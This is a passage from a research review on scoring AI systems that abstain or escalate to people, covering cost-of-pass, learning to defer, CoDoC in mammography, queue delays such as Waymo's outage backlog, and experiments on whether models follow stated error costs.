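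The same assumption may explain why taking the majority vote of three or four answers did not reduce the lowest achievable cost on any of the six datasets Erol and colleagues tested. Voting makes a wrong final answer less likely, but here a wrong answer adds only the cost of another attempt. Lee and colleagues, in contrast, found repeated answers useful for deciding which answers were safe to release. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could be worthwhile where errors carry extreme penalties.

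Zellinger and Thomson raise a different objection, that repeated attempts at the same question are not independent draws at the model's overall accuracy. A model that gets 80% of tickets right may fail every time on the other 20%. This is a good reason not to divide by a benchmark's average accuracy. It is a weaker objection to the formula as Erol and colleagues define it, because they estimate R separately for each problem from repeated attempts. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass on that problem is infinite, and the work goes to the expert.

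The second measure includes the cost of checking. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and slide decks. On the 220 tasks they used for this comparison, an expert took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. If the expert tries the model once and does the work herself when she is not satisfied, the expected cost is

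M + V + (1 − w)·H

M is the cost of running the model, V is the cost of the review, and H is the cost of doing the task by hand. The win rate w is how often graders preferred the model's version to a human expert's.

For GPT-5, with a 39% win rate, this comes to about $307, so using the model is 1.18 times cheaper than working without it. Comparing only the model's bill with the expert's pay would make it look 474 times cheaper. GPT-4o, with a 12.5% win rate, raised the total cost because the expert spent more time reviewing its work than she saved by using it. At these prices, a model needs a win rate of about 24% to be worth trying.

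The expert can also try the model up to n times before taking over. The expected cost is then

(M + V)·(1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ·H

As n grows, this approaches (M + V)/w, the cost-of-pass with the cost of a review added to every attempt. For GPT-5, that would cut the cost of the work by a factor of 1.63. Patwardhan and colleagues think this undervalues the model, because an expert would improve her instructions after each failure. On the other hand, the calculation uses the average win rate, although the model may fail some tasks on every attempt.

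Adding the review is a big improvement, but the formula still assumes that the reviewer is always right, while human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out poor work by the human expert and the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts who looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so many of the tasks that the formula charges for in full might not need an expert to redo them.

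The formula has no term for abstention, although abstaining could save money here. If GPT-5 declined only the tasks where its work would lose, and all of them, the expert could start on those tasks at once without reviewing its work first. The average cost would fall from $307 to about $254. Working without the model costs 1.42 times as much as that.

The table applies the three approaches to a support ticket, assuming that checking a reply takes $3 of a clerk's time. The alternative is a clerk who costs $8 and makes no mistakes in the first two rows, and an escalation that costs $10.50 in the third.

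| Measure | How a wrong reply comes to light | Expected cost of using the model | Use the model if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-pass | Always, at no cost | 0.20/p | 2.5% |
| Review after one attempt | A clerk checks every reply and is always right | 0.20 + 3 + 8(1 − p) | 40% |
| Price of error | Nobody checks before the customer gets it | 0.20 + 50(1 − p) | 79% |

The thresholds differ so much mainly because of who bears the cost of a wrong reply. In the first row, a wrong reply costs another 20 cents; in the second, it takes a clerk's time; and in the third, it reaches the customer. Cost-of-pass suits a program with reliable tests, and the review formula suits a report that an expert will read anyway. Scoring a support agent that replies to customers directly requires the price of error.

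Erol and colleagues describe how to extend their measure to a support centre. The cost of an attempt would include an expert's time to review the conversation and a charge for each failure she misses or has to fix, with larger charges for serious mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. The measure would then be much closer to the company's actual costs, but their main results don't include these additions.

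### An IT service desk

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies Chow's rule to 47,837 real support tickets. The system sends each ticket to one of eight queues, such as hardware or access, or defers it to a person. A correct route costs 0, human triage costs 1 and a wrong route costs 5. Routing is therefore cheaper on average than triage when the chance of being right is above 0.80. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 4 in the previous section's scoring rule.

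The main test used a simple classifier based on how often words and pairs of words appear in a ticket. Gupta tried five confidence thresholds on one part of the data, picked the cheapest, and then tested it on 9,567 other tickets. The results were:

| Policy | Tickets routed | Right among those routed | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route everything | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
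| Threshold 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |

The chosen threshold of 0.60 cut the cost by 38.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35.7% to 40.4%. Wrong routes fell from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%, close to the rate at setting B in the ticket example.

A threshold of 0.60 did better than the 0.80 given by the costs because the classifier's stated confidence was too low. Based on the published figures, the classifier was right about 73% of the time on tickets with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 85% of the time on those between 0.6 and 0.7. A stated confidence of 0.60 was therefore close to a true probability of 0.80. A company that applied Chow's rule directly to the stated confidence would have saved only 27.2%.

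Gupta tested four language models, with and without examples in the prompt, on 1,000 of the tickets. All four did much worse than a small language model trained on the service desk's own tickets, which sent 87.9% to the right queue. The best of the four, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, sent 47.7% to the right queue. GPT-4o-mini with examples stated 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on only 45.9%.

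Gupta then converted the models' stated confidence into estimated probabilities, using another set of tickets with known answers, and applied the threshold of 0.80. In seven of the eight tests, the models deferred every ticket, at a cost of 1 each. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 routed 19 tickets, all correctly, and the average cost fell to 0.981 per ticket. Deferring everything was sensible here because sending every ticket to the queue Haiku chose would have cost about 2.6 per ticket.

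This comparison is weak evidence about language models in general. The trained classifiers learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models were given the queue names and at most 24 examples, with no explanation of what each queue was for. Without that explanation, "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" are hard to tell apart. The language models were also small or cheap, and much less capable than the strongest available in 2026.

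Gupta acknowledges that the prices are illustrative. He tried 16 combinations of them, and in 14 the chosen policy beat both routing everything and deferring everything. A company would still have to estimate its own costs before relying on a threshold. It could start from industry figures, such as the North American average Gupta cites of $17.19 for handling an IT ticket by phone.

Gupta also assumes that people always send deferred tickets to the right queue. If they misrouted 5% of them, at the same cost of 5 per mistake, the average cost of triage would rise from 1 to 1.25 per ticket, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.75.

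## Scoring the final result after a person has acted

A customer who asks for a refund wants the right decision and usually doesn't mind whether a model or a clerk makes it. The fifth approach therefore evaluates the system together with the people who receive its escalations. The evaluator follows each task to its end and gives a correct result the same credit whether the system or a person produced it.

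The table does this for the 1,000 tickets, keeping the earlier assumption that clerks get 5% of tickets wrong.

| Setting | Right replies from the model | Right replies from clerks | Total right | Tickets clerks handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| B | 665 | 285 | 950 | 300 |
| C | 396 | 570 | 966 | 600 |
| No model | 0 | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |

Setting A completes the most tickets without help but comes last on accuracy. B is as accurate as a desk staffed only by clerks and needs 30% of their work. C beats both the model and the clerks alone, because the model keeps only the 400 tickets on which it is more accurate than they are. The last column has to appear beside the total, because otherwise a system that escalates every ticket would look as good as B.

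The clerks' 5% error rate is an average over all tickets, but the system escalates the hard ones. Suppose clerks get 30 of B's 300 escalated tickets wrong and would get 20 of the other 700 wrong. They still average 5%, but B's total falls to 935, which is worse than having no model. The evaluator therefore needs to know how accurate people are on the escalated tickets.

### Escalating where the person is better

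A confidence threshold makes a system escalate when it is unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that the decision should also depend on who takes over, an approach they call learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is often wrong about the kind that lacks pigment. If the doctor who takes over is even less accurate on those cases, the model's uncertain answer is better. The model should hand over more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest when the doctor knows the illness well.

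Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the aim as a single loss for the model and the person together:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the case, y the right answer, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's. The rule r(x) is 0 if the model answers and 1 if it escalates. Each term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the share of all cases that end in a wrong answer, from either source. To minimise it, the system should escalate a case when

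P(the person is right | x) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right | x)

This comparison depends on the clerks' accuracy as well as the model's confidence. Suppose the 1,000 tickets fall into three kinds, and the clerks are much more accurate on some kinds than on others.

| Kind of ticket | Number | Model would get right | Clerks would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and opening hours | 400 | 396 | 396 |
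| Refunds | 300 | 269 | 297 |
| Faults in a discontinued product | 300 | 135 | 120 |

The company can escalate at most 300 tickets. A confidence threshold escalates the product faults, as setting B does, and the team gets 785 tickets right, fewer than the 800 the model gets right with no escalation. Learning to defer escalates the refunds, where the model is right about 90% of the time and clerks 99%, and the team gets 828 right.

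Measures based only on the model's answers give a better score to the worse choice, escalating the product faults. Coverage is 70% for both choices, but selective risk is 5% when the system escalates the product faults and 24% when it escalates the refunds. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the scores are 560 and 24, respectively. On the cost–accuracy chart, both choices cost $140, but the model completes 665 tickets in the first case and 531 in the second.

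Neither choice accounts for the clerks' time. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra charge for asking the person, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as α times the expert's error plus a fixed amount β. At the earlier prices, α is $50 and β is $8. Escalating also saves the $0.20 model fee, so the net charge is $7.80, and escalation is worthwhile only if the clerk's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least 7.80/50, or about 16 percentage points. The gap on refunds is 9 points, so the company should not escalate them unless an error costs more than about $84.

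If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, the comparison reduces to a fixed confidence threshold, which is Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to reject is this special case of learning to defer. An expert who never makes mistakes also meets this condition, and researchers still often assume such an expert. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when it is worth having a person check an AI's verdict, and assumes that the person always reveals the truth. Patwardhan and colleagues also assumed in GDPval that the reviewing expert is right.

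Economists have put the general point in a form that needs no classifier. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025), in *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind*, consider researchers who predict how well a policy will work for different groups of people, and who may decline to predict for some groups until they have more data. The loss is

R = Σ p(x) · [ π(x) · (f(x) − τ(x))² + (1 − π(x)) · c(x) ]

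where p(x) is the weight of group x, τ(x) is the true effect and f(x) is the prediction. The researchers set π(x) to 1 if they report the prediction and 0 if they hold back. Breza and colleagues link the cost of holding back, c(x), to the expected squared error of the prediction that researchers could make after a follow-up experiment. A bigger follow-up makes that error smaller, so holding back becomes cheaper. When they reanalysed an anti-poverty programme tested in six countries, they set aside about 15% of the observations in this way.

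The loss from not answering, c(x), depends on who decides next, if anyone does. When a support desk system escalates a ticket, c(x) is the expected loss when a clerk handles that kind of ticket, plus the charge for the clerk's time. When the system abstains, nobody decides next, so c(x) is what the customer loses by getting no answer.

The joint loss can also change which model a developer should train. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between categories. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained without regard to the expert is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. One trained with the joint loss leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the smaller group well. This second classifier would do badly if tested alone, but it and the expert together make fewer errors.

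Fairness between groups can change in the same way. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some patients, Madras and colleagues propose that a less biased model decide more of those patients' cases itself. They tested the method on simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain. The tests therefore show that the method can exploit such differences in bias, but not how large the differences are in practice.

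### Deferral in medical imaging

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The system divided the cases between them, which cut the number that radiologists had to assess by 74–92%.

The best-known system of this kind is CoDoC, which Google researchers built for screening images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe it in a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, since regulators or the manufacturer may not allow changes, and adds a small second model that decides whose opinion to use:

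1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
2. At each confidence score, estimate how often the AI is right and how often the clinicians are, with a chosen weight on missed disease against false alarms.
3. Smooth these estimates, because the data contain few cases of disease.
4. Defer to clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage.

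Those need not be the lowest scores. On the tickets above, CoDoC's method would escalate the refunds and keep the product faults. But it uses only the score, so it couldn't distinguish between two kinds of ticket on which the model is equally confident.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In British screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements.

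| Who decides | Share of cancers found | Share of women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned to find cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The strategy in the last row beats double reading on both measures. At these rates, it would find about three more cancers and raise roughly 200 fewer false alarms, with 66% less work for radiologists. (The fall in false alarms is 25% in the abstract, but about 21% when calculated from the rates in the table.) The strategy in the row above would find about 14 more cancers but raise roughly 250 more false alarms. The preprint calls its clearance rate "non-inferior", but the non-inferiority tests allowed a loss of up to five percentage points,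 which would mean more than twice as many false alarms as double reading.

CoDoC also needs the AI and the clinician to make different mistakes. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved the results.

The main weakness of the study is that no radiologist received a case from CoDoC. When the system deferred, the researchers looked up what radiologists had decided about that mammogram between 2012 and 2015. Those radiologists were reading an ordinary mix of images and didn't know which ones a model would later defer. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical". Ridley reports in *Radiologists and AI* that a German study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight screening sites was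 also retrospective.

A prospective trial avoids this problem, because radiologists work with the system while it runs. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial in which software excluded the examinations it rated low-risk and radiologists read only the rest, about a third of the total. The screening programme detected 15% more cancers, but it also recalled almost 15% more women for further tests. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

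Excluding examinations cannot by itself increase the number of cancers detected, so apart from chance, the gain must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read. Perhaps the software helped them, or they read more carefully because the remaining images were riskier. This gain would not have appeared in decisions recorded under the old routine. A final score also requires someone to decide how many extra recalls one more detected cancer is worth.

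### How people decide when a model has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people decide differently when they know that a model has deferred. The 198 participants, recruited online, judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80 photographs, which the researchers chose so that its prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

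Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% across the two conditions with a prediction and 60.2% across the two without.

Showing the prediction lowered people's accuracy because they and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When the model was right, seeing its prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points compared with no message. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9%, worse than tossing a coin. At these rates, showing the prediction would help if the model were right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. It was right on 57.7% of the deferred cases in the full test set, so showing the prediction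 in normal use would lower accuracy by less than one point. Similarly, whether it helps a support desk to attach the model's draft reply to each escalated ticket depends on how good the drafts are.

The experiment also shows that average accuracy can be a poor predictor of accuracy on escalated cases. In the project's historical records, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of all photographs. The experiment's participants had less practice and an especially hard selection of photographs. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In the real mix of deferred photographs, their accuracy would be about 60%, against 57.7% for the model. Escalating to them would therefore have raised accuracy on those photographs by only about 2 percentage points, while a calculation using the 96% figure would have predicted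 a large gain.

Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact effects to carry over to other tasks or to experts. Two specialists who knew the Serengeti photographs took the same test. Both did better when told that the model had deferred, though the other effects differed somewhat. Two people are too few to show how clerks or radiologists would respond.

### Time, queues and capacity

Escalated cases probably take longer than average ones. Bondi and colleagues estimate 5–10 seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one. They calculate that the model would cut a month's work from 302 hours to about three, because people would look at 1,000 photographs instead of 109,000. But they get 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every photograph. If the easy ones take one second each, the original work is about 33 hours. The model still saves roughly nine-tenths of the time, but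 the 1% of photographs that it defers account for over 8% of the original work.

CoDoC's 66% saving is in the number of mammogram readings, which may differ from the saving in time. If each remaining mammogram took twice as long to read as the average one did before, the saving in time would be about a third. To measure the time saved, an evaluator has to time people on the cases they receive, including the time spent finding out what the system has already done. Bondi and colleagues recommend collecting timings in later experiments.

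Two systems with equal scores can also leave people with very different amounts of work. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared ways of choosing which patients with suspected fluid around the lungs to defer to a person. Standard learning to defer and a version that also used the model's uncertainty reached the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The standard method deferred 69% of patients, while the version that used uncertainty deferred 36%.

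Even a decision that takes little time to make is of little use if the customer waits too long for it. Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive each day and the clerks can settle 400. They keep up at setting B, but setting C sends them 600, so the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 1,000 after five days. Setting C would still eventually reach its total of 966 right replies, but many customers would have given up by then.

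Waits grow long well before clerks reach full capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one clerk and tickets arriving at random, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the clerk is busy. If handling a ticket averages 12 minutes, the average wait is 48 minutes when the clerk is busy 80% of the time and 108 minutes at 90%, so an eighth more escalations more than doubles the wait. The delay caused by one escalation therefore depends on how many others arrive with it, which a fixed penalty per escalation doesn't reflect.

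Waymo's driverless taxis provided an example on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Such a request is closer to a clarifying question than to an escalation, since the car goes on driving afterwards, but the car still has to wait for a person to respond. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more.

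The delays also affected people who weren't Waymo's customers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. At a city hearing the following March, Waymo said it had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. California law now requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

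A test of one car at one junction would have missed these problems. Asking for confirmation may be the right choice when a single light fails and an operator is free, but it is a much worse choice when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. Stanford CIS points out that stalled taxis also blocked other taxis, so operators may have needed to move particular cars first. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed "more decisively". In effect, it reduced the number of requests to suit the number of operators available. A support desk could face a similar surge if a faulty update locked thousands of customers out of their accounts.

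Company reports often give the escalation rate but little information about what happens after escalation. Salesforce (2026), which sells AI agents for customer service, reports that 32% of its agents' conversations went to a person and that this rate held steady as use grew. It also says that its AI agents handled 170 times more service chats than in previous years. At a constant rate, the number of escalated chats would also have grown about 170-fold, although many of those customers might otherwise have gone straight to a person. The report doesn't give waiting times, handling times or the share of escalated chats that people resolved, so readers can't tell whether staff kept up. It also includes only businesses that had agents running in every month of the study, which leaves out any that tried them and stopped. Willing (2026), in the trade report *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption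 Is Accelerating*, also mentions unclear measures of success.

### Objections to scoring the whole team

Testing the whole team costs far more than running a benchmark. Bondi and colleagues collected 15,840 judgements to compare four messages on 80 photographs, and they could use members of the public at £7 each, whereas a hospital would need radiologists. Small tests can also miss effects of the size they found. With 300 escalated cases in each of two groups, and people right about 60% of the time, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, which is larger than a true difference of 3.5 points. An updated model may also escalate different cases, so old results for the team may no longer apply.

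Evaluators can reduce the cost by replaying old human decisions, as Dvijotham and colleagues did. Replaying is a sensible way to discard poor escalation rules, but the Serengeti experiment shows why it can't replace a live test. A company could replay several thousand past tickets to choose a setting, then measure its clerks on a few hundred real escalations before relying on the result.

A team's result may also be a poor guide to how well the system will work elsewhere. If the pharmacy's clerks are good at the questions the model gets wrong, its system will do well, but a games shop with the same model and different clerks may see no gain. However, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports that the benefit persisted with clinicians whose decisions were not in the training data. Madras and colleagues also expect some patterns of human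 error to be common to many decision-makers, so developers could train on data from a mixed group. But shared patterns among radiologists reading similar images are weak evidence about support clerks, who may work from different policies and records. Staff also join, leave and learn, and some research, such as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), deals with experts who vary.

Strong staff can also hide a weak model. In one of CoDoC's American tests, the AI alone found 86.7% of cancers and correctly cleared only 70.0% of women without cancer. The radiologists alone scored 96.7% and 84.5% on these measures, and the two together scored 96.7% and 90.9%. A hospital that saw only the combined result would not know how much it depended on its radiologists, or what would happen if they were unavailable. Similarly, if a rival model on the support desk made 20 errors instead of 4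 on the 400 tickets that C answers, the team's accuracy would fall only from 96.6% to 95%. Developers therefore have good reason to keep testing models alone, since a team's score may not show whether a new version has improved.

Next to the total, an evaluator can report the model's accuracy on the tickets it answered and the clerks' accuracy on the tickets they received, but both figures depend on which tickets the system escalates. In the example with three kinds of ticket, escalating refunds instead of product faults lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 76% and raises the clerks' from 40% to 99%, although neither the model nor the clerks have changed. To compare two models or two groups of clerks fairly, the evaluator has to give both the same tickets.

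## Whether the scoring rule changes how systems behave

Kalai and colleagues expect systems to abstain more once benchmarks penalise wrong answers. A sceptic can reply that language models don't act on stated payoffs. On this view, a support model that answers all 1,000 tickets today would still answer them all under a new rule, and only its score would change.

An evaluator or user can state payoffs in the prompt, or a developer can use them as rewards in training. Kalai and colleagues rely mostly on training, but their open rubrics also require models to respond to payoffs stated in the prompt. A model that ignores a stated penalty might still have learned from the same penalty during training, so each method needs separate evidence.

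### Telling a model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how prompts affect escalation. They gave eight models from four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral) decisions that people had already made. Four datasets covered loan approvals, whether Wikipedia comments were toxic, which of two films a viewer preferred, and hotel cancellations. A fifth, on moral dilemmas for driverless cars, served as a side check. Each model first predicted the human decision, then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

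Most prompts gave every model the same signal of how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. All eight models escalated less as that number rose, but their implicit thresholds, the accuracy at which they escalated half the time, varied widely. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the fitted line stayed above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. At the ticket prices used earlier, the right threshold is about 79%, so GPT-5-mini would probably send too many doubtful replies and Llama 3.3 70B would leave most of the work to clerks.

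DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Some prompts also specified that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

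| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen until it could reason at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini gained 11 points when only the cost was stated, even though, according to the paper's introduction, this has no effect without reasoning. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may explain the difference. The sceptic's claim is therefore too strong for models that reason, though the reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

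Fine-tuning did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice every time on the film dataset, which it had not seen in training. When they removed the signal, its share of right choices on two of the other datasets fell to about 84%, and to 48–68% at the 4:1 cost ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually 75–85%. An invented figure in that range does no harm when errors cost 50 times as much as escalations, because the model should escalate whether the figure is 75% or 85%.

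These experiments show that a small model can learn to apply a cost rule when someone supplies the probability, but a support desk seldom has a reliable probability for each ticket. The tasks also had only two possible answers, and the commercial models tested were OpenAI's smaller ones.

### Wording can matter more than the numbers

A prompt that states a payoff usually also tells the model that it may abstain, and either part could change its behaviour. Moon (2026) separated the two effects in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at different thresholds, with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

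| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model more cautious, but it lowered abstention by 5.5 points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. At 93%, abstention with the line had little room to rise, but Moon tested four other models that abstained on 38–66% of the questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

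Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, unless the new threshold changes its confidence in the answer. Without the extra line, one checkpoint broke this pattern on 40% of the questions.

To test whether these models failed because they couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, although on only 20 questions. But when they had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Comparing two numbers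 in a prompt was evidently easier for them than comparing a threshold with their own uncertainty.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from prompts in *I-CALM*. They ask the model for its confidence, tell it that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, and give it five principles about truthfulness and evidence. If the model abstains, they then ask for its best guess to check whether abstaining avoided an error. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong. Without the stated scores, it answered 76% and got 43% of those wrong.

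Zong and colleagues compared the full prompt with two simpler versions, one without the principles and one that also lacked the reward for abstaining. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the full prompt was best at making models abstain on wrong answers rather than right ones. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, adding the principles brought the largest improvement, so these models responded more to general advice than to the payoffs.

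Another test changed the payoffs by a factor of 100. Originally, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering was better than abstaining when the probability of being right was above 0.7. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points moved that threshold to 0.994, so a model that maximised its score would have abstained on nearly everything. But the share of its wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld barely changed, going from 48% to 47%. When Zong and colleagues instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the share rose to 78%. A right answer still earned only 1 point, so a model that maximised its score would never have answered, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

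GPT-5 mini seems to have treated the reward as a hint about how cautious to be rather than using it in a calculation. In Kalai and colleagues' wording, the threshold is also the reward for abstaining, but raising it barely changed how Moon's models behaved. Moon suggests that whether there is a reward matters more than how large it is. The jump to 78% suggests that size can matter when the reward is extreme, at least for GPT-5 mini.

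### Confidence drives abstention, but not by the stated rule

Models have some internal signal of their uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

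To test for cause and effect, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it was reading the questions. They first found the direction in which this activity differed between confident and unconfident answers. Pushing the activity towards low confidence raised abstention from 28.2% to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. However, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found that ten models often answered unanswerable questions despite internal signs that the questions were unanswerable.

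Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious: at a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained too rarely, on under 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later results therefore show that a prompt can make it respond to the threshold, but not that an ordinary user's prompt would.

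*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes *RiskEval*, a test in which models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0 to 100, and asked for their confidence. The stated confidence was often informative, but models kept answering when the penalty was high. They would have scored much better if a separate rule had decided whether to answer by comparing their stated confidence with the threshold.

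A company can add such a rule in ordinary software. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was true, then using questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. At 0.5, the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the rule sometimes scored worse than abstaining on everything. A support desk would need its own labelled tickets and would have to keep checking that new tickets resembled them.

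### Tests on larger commercial models

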